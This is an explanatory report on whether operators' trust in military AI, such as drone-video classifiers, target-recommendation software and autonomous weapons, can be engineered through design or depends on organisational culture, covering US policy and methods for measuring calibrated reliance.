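# Can trust in military AI be built into system design, or does it depend on organisational culture?

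## What trust in a military AI system means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find vehicles in drone footage, suggest targets, draft intelligence reports and guide weapons. In most of these uses, a person must still decide how far to rely on the software's output. This report calls that person the operator, whether they are the soldier at the screen, the analyst who passes a finding on or the commander who acts on it. Research on trust in automation draws on decades of experience with autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls. Much of it is about why operators rely on equipment that is failing or ignore equipment that is working well.

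Suppose an analyst is watching video from a drone above a road. The software draws a box around a truck and labels it a missile launcher. In a few seconds the truck will be under trees. The analyst can pass the alert to a commander who has an aircraft nearby, or hold it back and look again, but the truck will probably be gone by then.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to depend on machines, gives a widely used definition of trust as a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and risk. The analyst is in such a situation, because they want to find launchers and leave other trucks alone but cannot be sure of doing either, and a mistake may get someone killed. Wisniewski and colleagues note that trust is not a relevant attitude where the system is certain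 to help.

Trustworthiness refers to the properties of the software that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. Lee and See equate it with the system's capability. For the analyst, it means how often a box labelled "launcher" contains a launcher under the current conditions, including the light, the height, and an enemy who may be using decoys.

A person relies on a system when they act on its output or leave a task to it. Here, that means passing the alert on. Lee and See separate trust from reliance using a chain they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the system shape an attitude towards it, which is trust. That attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to a behaviour, which is reliance, if circumstances allow.

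An analyst's trust in a label does not always determine what the analyst does with it. The analyst may doubt the label but pass it on anyway, because there is no time to check or because the commander complained that the last alert came late. Another analyst may believe the label but fail to act on it because the control for sending it is buried three menus down. Some researchers define trust as the willingness to rely on something, or even as the resulting behaviour. Lee and See reject both definitions because they confuse the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation. The distinction matters for any argument about how to produce the right behaviour. A better display might improve the analyst's opinion of the software without changing what the analyst does, while an order from above can change the analyst's behaviour overnight even if that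 opinion stays the same.

### Use, misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley, writing in 1997 about automation in general, introduced the standard names for the ways reliance goes wrong. They define use as the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse, which implies no bad intent, is relying on automation too much, which leads people to stop monitoring it or to make biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

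Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse most often to false alarms. Designers choose how to trade false alarms against missed detections, often without considering how rarely there is anything to detect. If launchers almost never travel on the analyst's road, even a good detector will mostly box ordinary trucks, and the analyst will learn to ignore the boxes.

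Parasuraman and Riley use a further term, abuse, for when designers automate a function and managers introduce it without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with the tasks the machine does not do. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, and responsibility for it lies partly with engineers and partly with the organisation that buys and fields the equipment.

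Two other terms describe errors in particular decisions. Automation bias means following a system's output when it is wrong, or failing to act because the system gave no alert. The analyst commits it by passing on a fuel tanker that the system labelled as a launcher, or by missing a real launcher because no box appeared. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) describes the underlying tendency as favouring information from automated systems over other sources. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a system's output when it is right. Disuse is broader, since it also covers a unit that never turns the software on.

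Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how well the system performs, case by case where possible. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They add two refinements:

- Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. An analyst who feels much the same about an excellent detector and a mediocre one has poor resolution.
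- Specificity is how closely trust follows the particular function in use and the conditions of the moment. Suppose the software is reliable on open roads at noon and poor at dusk. An analyst who thinks of it as "fairly good" has the average right and will still trust it too much every evening.

An operator whose trust is perfectly calibrated will still make errors. If the software is right nine times in ten and the analyst has nothing else to go on, following it may be sensible every time, but the analyst will still misidentify about one truck in ten. One bad outcome is therefore weak evidence that an operator's trust is badly calibrated, and researchers who want to measure reliance need to compare a series of decisions with the truth.

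### What the operator can check

"Military AI" covers systems with little in common. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one type often does not apply to another, and that people in these debates should name the system they mean. For trust, a useful distinction between systems is what the operator can verify. Lee and See divide the relevant information into performance (what the system does and how well it has done it), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for).

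The analyst's software is an image classifier, a program that labels what appears in a picture. Wood and colleagues describe models of this kind that pick out weapons, soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live video. The software's great advantage is that the analyst can check the label on a truck by looking at the truck on the screen. This check is weaker when the truck is only a few blurred pixels, and it doesn't help the analyst find a launcher the software missed, because there is no box around it. Some recognition tasks, such as identifying faces, are even harder to judge by looking. Clearview AI, which has offered its facial recognition system to Ukraine, says it has compiled 10 billion images of faces, and Wood and colleagues regard the system's overall reliability as unclear.

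Target-recommendation software goes further and proposes people, vehicles or buildings to strike. It may do so by combining many kinds of data. Palantir's MetaConstellation, which Wood and colleagues discuss as a tool for processing intelligence, illustrates the range by combining data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-identification signals and social media posts. An operator can check the items behind a recommendation if the software displays them and there is time to open them, but it is much harder to see how the software weighed them against one another. A photograph may also not settle whether a building is a headquarters, because that has to be inferred from other information.

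A large language model, software trained on very large amounts of text to generate new text, can draft a briefing or an intelligence report. The operator can check each statement against the source documents, but a thorough check means reading them, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Errors may also be hard to notice without checking, because a false sentence may read as smoothly as a true one.

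These are all decision-support systems, which give people information or recommendations but leave the decision to them. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it, so the operator has to do most of the checking before launch. The operator can consider what kinds of target the weapon is meant to attack, in what area and for how long, and how it performed in tests. What the operator can verify after launch depends on whether a communications link survives.

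### In, on and out of the loop

Separate terms describe how much a person does while a weapon finds and strikes targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches these terms to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. This category includes some guided missiles that steer themselves after launch. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

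The terms do not exactly match the official ones. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in full in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), explicitly includes supervised weapons that an operator can override. The current wording dates from January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that this version dropped "human" before "operator" but still defined an operator as a person. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days.

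It is also not always obvious which category a weapon belongs to. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. A person selected the formation, so there was a human in the loop, but it is uncertain whether that selection still covers a drone that searches the surrounding area for individual tanks.

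As Horowitz (2025) observes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite such a rule. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains does not mean manual control of the weapon. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so on the usual reading it does not cover the analyst's software. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that the directive should cover more, because software that fuses sensor data, picks targets and directs drones to them is selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense, even though the software never leaves the ground.

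Terms such as "in the loop" have a serious limitation for assessing trust, because they describe a person's place in the sequence but not how closely that person pays attention. An analyst who approves every alert within two seconds is in the loop, yet the results would be the same if the software sent its alerts straight to the aircraft.

### Design and organisation

Whether trust can be built into design depends on what design includes, which here is the interface, the controls, the thresholds and the tests. The interface is the main source of transparency, which is information given to the operator about what a system is doing, why, and how likely it is to be right. The controls include the override, which lets a person reject, change or stop a system's action. A threshold is the score above which a system reports or acts on something as a target or threat, so lowering it puts more detections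 on the analyst's screen. Tests show where the system works and where it does not.

Organisation means training, written procedure, culture and staffing, which decides how many screens the analyst has to watch. Culture is the shared habits, incentives and expectations, as distinct from written procedures, that shape how a unit uses its equipment. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, contrasts culture with the engineering ambition to "build trust into the system", and points out that units have their own attitudes to technology, which training and exercises reinforce. Culture can affect trust before the first alert, because an analyst whose colleagues call the software useless does not start out neutral. Lee and See report that reputation and gossip affect how far people trust someone they have never dealt with. They expect something similar with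 machines, though in 2004 they found very little research on the point.

In official policy the two sides are closely linked. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators". Applying this design standard requires knowing what training the operators have had. The directive also requires the military services to certify that operators have had that training.

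Written procedure lies between design and culture. Suppose a headquarters rules that a second analyst must confirm every launcher before the alert goes to the commander. Like design, the rule is the same for every shift, and an inspector can read it. But it works only if tired people follow it, which depends on habit and on what their superiors tolerate. Engineers can make the rule part of the design by having the software block each alert until the second analyst has logged a confirmation. Conversely, if the manufacturer lets each headquarters change a threshold instead of fixing it in the design, the setting depends on who is in charge and how much pressure they are under.

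According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said an operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop. Just Security attributes this restraint to "system design and standard operating procedure" together. The balance between the two matters because a hurried crew cannot skip getting a person's consent if the software will not release the weapon without it, but a commander can withdraw the requirement if it exists only as a standing order.

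## The case for building trust into the system, and the objections of principle

People who want operators to trust military AI often argue that engineers should build the trust in. None of them lays out the reasoning in full, but a reconstruction of it would run as follows:

1. Judgement under stress varies from person to person, and habits vary from unit to unit.
2. A design feature works the same way in every unit that has the equipment, and engineers can test it in advance.
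3. Transparency shows operators when to rely on the system.
4. An override limits the damage when operators rely on it wrongly.
5. Therefore trust should be a requirement on the system, like its range or its weight.

An army that accepted this argument would buy software that marks the label "launcher" as doubtful once trees cover half the truck, and that lets the analyst watching the road recall an alert after sending it. The mark would appear however tired the analyst was, and whether or not the commander had been complaining about late alerts, so the army would not have to count on its night shift being as careful as its day shift.

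### How well the premises hold

The first premise is the easiest to accept. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a CSET report on human-machine teams, cites a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 per cent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States. Younger people trusted it more than older people. But a study of attitudes to robots found Americans the most positive. These results conflict and measure general attitudes, so they are a poor guide to how a particular unit will behave. They do make it unwise to assume that all soldiers, or all the armies in a coalition, start with the same level of trust.

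The second premise is true of the feature but not always of its effect. A score of 70 per cent looks the same on every screen, but an analyst who has dismissed false alarms all week may ignore it, while one whose commander has just reprimanded them for a late alert may pass it straight on. People's responses can therefore still vary in the way that building trust into the system was meant to prevent.

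Testing in advance also has a limit, because testers can only try the conditions they think of, and in a war the enemy will look for the ones they missed. Konaev and colleagues give the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the software recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations but dealt badly with people who behaved unexpectedly, for instance by walking alongside a bicycle.

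The third and fourth premises are in tension with the first. Someone has to see the doubtful mark, understand it and have time to act on it. An override also depends on someone noticing the error and feeling free to intervene. If stress makes people's judgement too unreliable to depend on, it will also affect how they use displays and overrides. A defender of the argument can reply that a good display takes a tired person less effort to use than a bad one. That is plausible, but only experiments on human performance can settle it.

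Some features avoid this difficulty because they don't need anyone's attention at the time. Software can withhold its label in conditions where it failed its tests, and a weapon's software can stop it from flying outside a set area. The argument is therefore stronger for limits the machine enforces by itself than for information it gives the operator. But such limits mean the software will sometimes withhold a correct label.

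The conclusion also uses the word "trust" loosely. Trust is an attitude, which a contract cannot specify. Konaev and colleagues quote a 2017 Center for Naval Analyses report on this point: "trust is not an innate trait of the system." A contract can, however, specify trustworthiness, along with the information and controls that might help an operator's trust match it.

### Versions of the argument

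Konaev and colleagues describe the engineering version in most detail. Developers consult the people who will use the system, work out what those people need to judge it, write this into the original requirements, and certify the result through testing. Their example is a supply convoy with some driverless trucks. A soldier driving one of the other trucks needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle, so developers have to build the software from the start to answer "what if" questions in the soldier's language.

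Konaev and colleagues find it hard to imagine operators trusting a system without this kind of engineering, but they call such advances "necessary, but not sufficient". They also found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust directly. Most studied related properties of the machine, such as reliability and explainability, and they suggest this was partly because trust is hard to measure. If so, the preference for engineering in defence research is weak evidence that engineering works better than the alternatives.

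*Trust by Design* (Marijan, 2025), a policy brief for a Canadian think tank, takes its title phrase from work on industrial AI and gives it a much wider meaning. Marijan argues that reliance should be justified by "testable properties, enforceable processes and accountable actors", at the level of the system, the organisation and relations between states. She discusses press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target their software recommended, often only to confirm that the target was male. She cautions that Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so it is unclear how representative the accounts are. Her "by design" remedies include proper training for soldiers, continuous monitoring, and logs that someone reviews after an incident. For any AI that influences the use of force, she also proposes assessing how much work each operator has and who has the authority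 to abort.

Marijan includes states because of a different kind of mistake. If a drone strays out of its zone because of a classification error, the other side may take it for the start of an attack. A better display for the drone's operator won't reassure a foreign general, so she recommends that governments agree in advance on how to notify each other of such incidents. The wider meaning makes trust by design more complete, but it gives up the main attraction of the original argument. Engineers had hoped to work around the habits of organisations, and reviewing logs and limiting workloads depend on those same organisations.

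In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Balis and O'Neill (2022) put more weight on the organisation. They say that commanders and operators need to trust an AI system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, but that the organisation around it is the hardest and arguably most critical dimension of trust. Today's armed forces, they note, are still structured like the professional armies that came after Napoleon. Putting AI into their headquarters without changing how those headquarters make decisions would, in the paper's view, waste much of the benefit. Balis and O'Neill want forces to reconsider the size, location and composition of headquarters, and how they train commanders and manage their careers.

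Balis and O'Neill also reject the idea that more human oversight of the technology will prevent misuse, which counts against relying heavily on the override. Their conclusions about what matters most are a considered judgement based on published research and interviews with experts and users. They did not measure how much a new command structure improves reliance compared with a new interface.

Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, raises the question of who decides what counts as trustworthy. A former US Army officer and Pentagon official, he expects a different kind of system depending on the answer:

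- Engineers would define trustworthiness as technical assurance, such as resistance to tampering with the training data. Plummer expects systems that are secure but brittle, or that never fully reach the field.
- Lawyers and compliance officers would build the definition around explainability and a human in the loop. He thinks this would do more to establish who is to blame for a failure than to win wars.
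- Operators would ask whether the equipment is reliable, easy to use and resilient on the battlefield. They would measure trustworthiness by whether units adopt it.

Plummer wants the third definition to be decisive. He proposes that Congress require an operator trust assessment before an AI system enters production or deployment, weighed alongside criteria such as cybersecurity. The assessment would cover whether the system works with poor communications, reduces its users' mental load and fails gracefully, and whether users can connect it to other command-post systems without an engineering degree.

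These are useful questions, and an engineer in a laboratory may not think to ask them. But adoption measures reliance, and units can adopt a system that misleads them. An analyst may like software because it is quick and simple, even if it gives wrong answers with high confidence at dusk. Only the question about graceful failure partly addresses this problem, and it does not cover whether operators notice the failure. An assessment meant to produce calibrated trust would also have to record how often operators rejected the system's output when it was wrong.

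### What US policy asks of designers

US policy already makes several of these properties a condition of fielding a weapon. In a June 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote that the procedures in Directive 3000.09 ensure that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as intended, operate only within geographical limits, allow for termination and resist manipulation by an enemy (Gallego, 2026). Engineers can build all four properties into a weapon, and testers can examine them.

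The directive adds an organisational check. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its deployment, unless it meets specific exemptions, according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called the earlier version of this review "incredibly rigorous" and listed cyber weapons among the exempt categories. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the policy at the Pentagon, told reporters that the directive did not prohibit the development of any particular system, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch judged the 2023 version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

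The Pentagon's AI principles date from 2020 and apply to AI generally, including the analyst's software. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" is clearly a design requirement, since people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of the "traceable" principle, however, concerns staff. The 2023 directive, which took the principles into weapons policy, requires "relevant personnel" to "possess an appropriate understanding of the technology". Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that the directive does not explore how they are to acquire this understanding.

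These rules became less settled in 2026. Hegseth's AI strategy in January made faster adoption a priority, and a national security memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June, NSPM-11, also promoted it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the memorandum reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration. The memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 by early September and a review of the directive every year. The force of the 2020 principles in weapons programmes now depends partly on how much of the directive's 2023 text each revision keeps.

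The memorandum still uses the language of design. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that systems in the field must be "robust, steerable, controllable" and preserve clear lines of accountability. A summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that contracts must stop suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. "Controllable" therefore means controllable by the government, and the memorandum treats a supplier's ability to switch the software off as a danger.

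Gallego worried that a hurried rewrite could weaken testing and review, and so lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support software as well as by weapons, although the existing directive is usually read as not covering such software. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had dedicated staff for reducing civilian harm, which interface design cannot provide. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee approved new rules in July, although a committee vote does not by itself make law.

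### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

In *Trust but Verify* (2018), the philosophers Heather Roff and David Danks object that reliability is the wrong basis for trusting an autonomous weapon. They distinguish two kinds of trust. One depends only on predictability, and people can have it in a bridge or a rifle. The other, which people place in one another, depends on understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions.

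Roff and Danks argue that a truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough for operators to trust it on that basis, because it has to respond to complex and changing conditions. Operators would instead need the kind of trust a sergeant has in a soldier sent to attack a gun position in an unfamiliar street. The sergeant has never seen the soldier in that street, but knows that the soldier will hold fire if a family comes out of the house next door. In Roff and Danks's view, the way armed forces buy, train with and deploy equipment gives operators no means of developing that trust in a weapon.

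One reply is to define trust more modestly. Balis and O'Neill acknowledge that many people think moral integrity or intention separates trust from mere confidence. They use the word to mean positive expectations about how an AI system will behave, without assuming that it has motives. Lee and See's definition does not require the machine to have values either. This settles how to use the word, but the sergeant still needs a reason to expect the system to behave well on an unfamiliar street.

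Wood offers a more substantial reply, based on research by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman into the words people use about trust. They found that trust in performance involves being reliable and capable, while moral trust involves being sincere and ethical. Wood argues that an opaque system could earn all of these except sincerity through tests. If it always held back when the target was unclear or when it predicted heavy civilian casualties, people could reasonably call it ethical in this limited sense. It is unclear how a machine could be sincere. Wood also observes that people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds.

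This shows that moral trust need not depend on transparency. It does not fully answer Roff and Danks, because restraint in tests is still past performance, which they doubt will hold in new conditions. Designers can reduce the problem by limiting where a weapon operates, for how long and against what, so that it meets fewer situations its testers did not foresee. These limits also remove some of the flexibility that made autonomy attractive.

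The values could also be those of the people behind the system. Balis and O'Neill cite the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that nobody needs to trust an AI, because engineers can design it for accountability and people can answer for its failures. They themselves suggest that trust in more mature systems will usually include trust in the provider. The sergeant would then be relying on the values of those who built the weapon and approved its use.

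The objection has much less force against the analyst's software. It labels a truck, and people decide whether to strike. The first kind of trust is enough here, because the analyst needs to know how often the label is right in this light and at this height. The objection becomes stronger if the software begins to rank targets, since a ranking may include a judgement about how much civilian harm is acceptable.

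### Trust through working together

Wood proposes that operators think of themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. A dog's mind is opaque and it sometimes disobeys, yet armed forces have long trusted dogs with dangerous work. The handler cannot explain the dog's behaviour in detail but can sense when it is likely to go wrong. Wood argues that experienced pilots and tank commanders develop a similar sense of their machines, and that "the key is not transparency, but rather familiarity."

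Handlers would join while developers were still training the system. They would learn what data it was trained on, see the mistakes it made and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would be responsible for what it did and have a duty to halt a strike they judged too dangerous. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what had gone wrong and have a say in any retraining. Wood expects them to develop sound instincts, which matter when there is no time to read an explanation.

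This challenges the third premise of the design argument. If Wood is right, a better display helps less than months of shared work, and an explanation could do harm by giving the handler a false sense of security. But familiarity can mislead too. Wood notes that pet owners often trust an animal more than an animal psychologist would, but concedes that they don't always predict its behaviour as well. An operator can grow fond of a system without learning when it fails. In two stories Wood recounts from bomb-disposal teams, one soldier in tears brought in a robot for repair and asked whether the workshop could put "Scooby-Doo" back together, and another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot.

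Wood sets out several other limits to the analogy. Unlike a frightened dog's mistake, a fault in networked software can appear on many weapons at once. Software also fails for reasons that have no parallel in animals, such as poisoned training data or electronic interference, so the handler has to watch for different signs. A dog's character changes slowly, but an update can change how software behaves overnight, and instincts formed on the old version may then be wrong.

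Wood's approach also demands a great deal of the organisation, because armed forces would have to send future operators to work with developers and then keep them with the same system. Wood warns that an army cannot buy a trained AI and expect to use it well, any more than it could with a trained dog. NSPM-11 encourages the armed forces to adapt commercial and open-source AI, much of whose training will be over before any soldier sees the software. Handlers could still try to break it before deployment, but they would have missed the stage where Wood expects them to learn most.

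Wood presents the proposal as a sketch, leaves the technical and institutional details to later work, and says that only thorough research on real teams can show how explanations and familiarity combine. The proposal also depends on design, since a handler can learn a system's habits only if it behaves consistently and keeps records that people can examine.

### Whether the contrast is false

A final objection is that design and organisation are not alternatives, because engineers do not set a system's requirements by themselves. Someone in a ministry or headquarters writes the requirement that a detector miss no more than one launcher in twenty, or that a weapon wait for a person's consent. Someone else pays for the work, and a review board decides whether the result is good enough. Plummer's three definitions show how much depends on who makes these decisions. He expects that when the definitions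 conflict, the Pentagon will favour whatever is easiest to measure and defend in a programme review. A culture with that preference would affect the design of every interface the Pentagon buys.

The objection is correct that requirements come from organisations, but the distinction between design and culture can still be useful because an organisation's decisions can take effect in different ways. A buyer who builds a rule into the software, such as confirmation by a second analyst, has to make that decision well only once, and the rule reaches units whose commanders would never have chosen it. The software ensures that a second analyst confirms, but that analyst may still do so without looking.

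The same mechanism also spreads bad decisions. If the buyer sets the threshold too low, every analyst in the force receives too many false alarms, even in units that would have chosen a better one. Officials can also tighten or loosen the rules for weapons at the annual reviews under NSPM-11, and a software update can apply the changes to equipment already in use. Design offers some protection from a unit's mood or the pressure of a particular night, but much less from the priorities of the institution that buys the system.

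## How to tell whether an operator's trust matches the system's performance

Some armed forces hope to improve operators' trust through better displays, others through better training. To find out whether either works, researchers have to measure how much operators trust a system and compare this with how well it performs. They have no agreed way of doing this. A review by Kohn and colleagues, which *Proactive Computing* (2026) cites, covers 116 approaches to measuring trust in automation, using questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signals.

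### Three kinds of measure

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude. Jian and colleagues published one of the most widely used, the Trust in Automation Scale, in 2000. People rate from one to seven how far they agree with statements such as "The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome", and researchers reverse the scores for negative statements. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* tested the scale on scenarios describing various AI applications. Participants gave higher scores to systems that performed well or showed integrity, so the scale responds to differences that ought to affect trust. The study also produced a three-item version, and scores on it predicted whether people intended to rely on a system, which in Lee and See's chain is one step before reliance.

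Researchers often change the wording of trust questionnaires, which can alter what they measure. *Humans vs. Robots*, an experiment on pointing gestures, replaced "system" with "arm" because some people in the pilot thought "system" meant the stage set-up, although earlier work had advised against such changes. Even unaltered questionnaires are not interchangeable. *Multilevel Confirmatory Factor Analysis Reveals Two Distinct Human–Automation Trust Constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2025) compared Jian's scale with a later one by Chancey and colleagues and concluded that the two measure different things.

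Behavioural measures record whether operators pass an alert on, how often they override the system, and whether they open the data behind a recommendation. These measures are direct evidence of reliance, but they do not show why the operator relied on the system. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) therefore measured separately whether people spotted errors in an AI system's reasoning, whether they agreed with its verdict, and whether they said they would trust it with similar judgements.

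Physiological measures include heart rate and the brain's electrical responses to events. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* examined brain responses in a laboratory task, and *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied drivers. Sensors can record these signals throughout a task without interrupting it. But *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) points out that heart rate reflects stress and not necessarily trust. An analyst tracking a possible missile launcher could have a fast pulse for many other reasons, so these signals are hard to interpret by themselves.

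### Why people rely on systems they distrust

In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people received advice from an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to make false claims. Although participants got feedback on the answers and rated the assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, they followed its advice on 61 per cent of the final trials.

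*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation (0.425) between people's scores on a trust questionnaire and how often they followed an AI system's advice, so the scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. People with lower scores also made more use of the evidence behind the advice. "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed," one participant explained. An army that tried to raise low scores might therefore discourage operators from making useful checks.

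People sometimes rely on a system for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, found that students relied heavily on AI even though they were sceptical of its facts and mathematics, because asking a human expert might make them look incompetent. Interviews cannot show how common this is, but a junior analyst may rely on a system for the same reason rather than wake the unit's imagery specialist at night. If so, the unit's culture is causing the reliance, and a better display would do little to change it.

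Operators' opinions of a system can also change while its performance stays the same. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked people to review the boxes that a simulated detector had drawn around objects in pictures. Its accuracy never changed, yet participants in every condition thought it was getting worse. Those who had to correct the boxes rated it lower than those who only marked the labels right or wrong. In a second task, sorting texts by topic, people thought the system was improving, although its accuracy was also constant. A single questionnaire at the end of a shift may therefore partly reflect how much correcting the analyst did. Reviews cited in *Remotely seeing is believing* recommend combining questionnaires with measures of behaviour, and measuring trust before, during and after use.

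### Comparing reliance with the truth

Once researchers know whether each output was right, they can sort an operator's decisions into four groups:

| | Operator follows the output | Operator rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | *a*: correct reliance | *b*: algorithm aversion |
| **System is wrong** | *c*: automation bias | *d*: correct rejection |

The rate of automation bias is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the operator follows, and the rate of algorithm aversion is the share of its correct outputs that the operator rejects.

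- Automation bias rate = *c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)
- Algorithm aversion rate = *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

When the only possible answers are yes and no, rejecting a wrong output always produces the right answer, so the number of correct decisions is *a* + *d*. This does not hold when there are more possible answers, because an analyst can correctly reject the label "launcher" but then wrongly decide that the truck is a crane.

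Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions about trucks and gets 80 right. Two operators each follow it 80 times:

| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed (*a*) | 64 | 76 |
| Right outputs rejected (*b*) | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong outputs followed (*c*) | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (*d*) | 4 | 16 |
| Automation bias rate | 80% | 20% |
| Algorithm aversion rate | 20% | 5% |
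| Correct decisions | 68 | 92 |

Both operators match the system's average reliability, since they follow it 80 per cent of the time and it is right 80 per cent of the time. But the first operator follows 80 per cent of the right outputs and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, which is the same result, on average, as rejecting one output in five at random. They would do better to follow every output, which would give 80 correct decisions. The second operator can tell right outputs from wrong ones, and so does better than the software alone.

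Average calibration still matters when an operator cannot judge each output. Honeycutt and colleagues distinguish cooperative tasks, where people decide case by case how much to use the system, from delegative tasks, where they decide whether to trust it as a whole. Launching an autonomous weapon is closer to delegation. The operator cannot identify bad target selections in advance, so they need an accurate idea of how often the weapon will be wrong in the conditions it will face.

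Neither error rate is enough by itself. An operator who rejected all 100 outputs would have an automation bias rate of zero but make only 20 correct decisions. Every mistake within a group also counts equally in the rates, although following a false "launcher" label may kill a tanker's driver and following a false "no launcher" label may leave a launcher free to fire. Testers can account for this difference by filling in a separate table for each kind of output.

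Accurate systems are particularly hard to study this way because they seldom give the operator a wrong output to follow. If the software is right 99 times in 100, testers need about 2,000 cases to collect 20 errors. Even then, if an operator follows four of the 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their automation bias rate runs from about 6 to 44 per cent. Testers can plant extra errors, but operators who notice them may become more suspicious than they would be in service.

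### Recording the operator's first answer

An operator may agree with a right output because they trusted it, or because they had already reached the same answer. The table cannot separate the two. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice. Twenty of them dealt with this problem by having participants answer by themselves first, then showing the advice and allowing a change of mind. Many then calculated two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

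- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose the second operator had answered each case before seeing the system's output. Of the 80 cases the system got right, they first answered 70 correctly and ten incorrectly, then switched to the right answer in six of the ten. Their relative AI reliance is 60 per cent. Of the 20 cases the system got wrong, they first answered 18 correctly and kept 16 of those answers, so their relative self-reliance is 89 per cent. In the other two cases they made the same mistake as the system and kept it. The operator therefore began with 88 correct answers and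 ended with 92, because seeing the output led them to correct six mistakes and make two new ones. They followed 76 right outputs but would have given 70 of those answers anyway, which matters to an army deciding whether the software is worth buying.

These two measures ignore the 72 of 100 cases in which the first answer and the advice agree. In two of those cases both are wrong, and the agreement may make an operator more certain of the wrong answer. Cabitza and colleagues use a scheme that classifies all eight combinations of right and wrong across the first answer, the advice and the final decision. Raees and Papangelis found this scheme in only two of the 22 studies. Its labels can be confusing, since switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is called "beneficial over-reliance".

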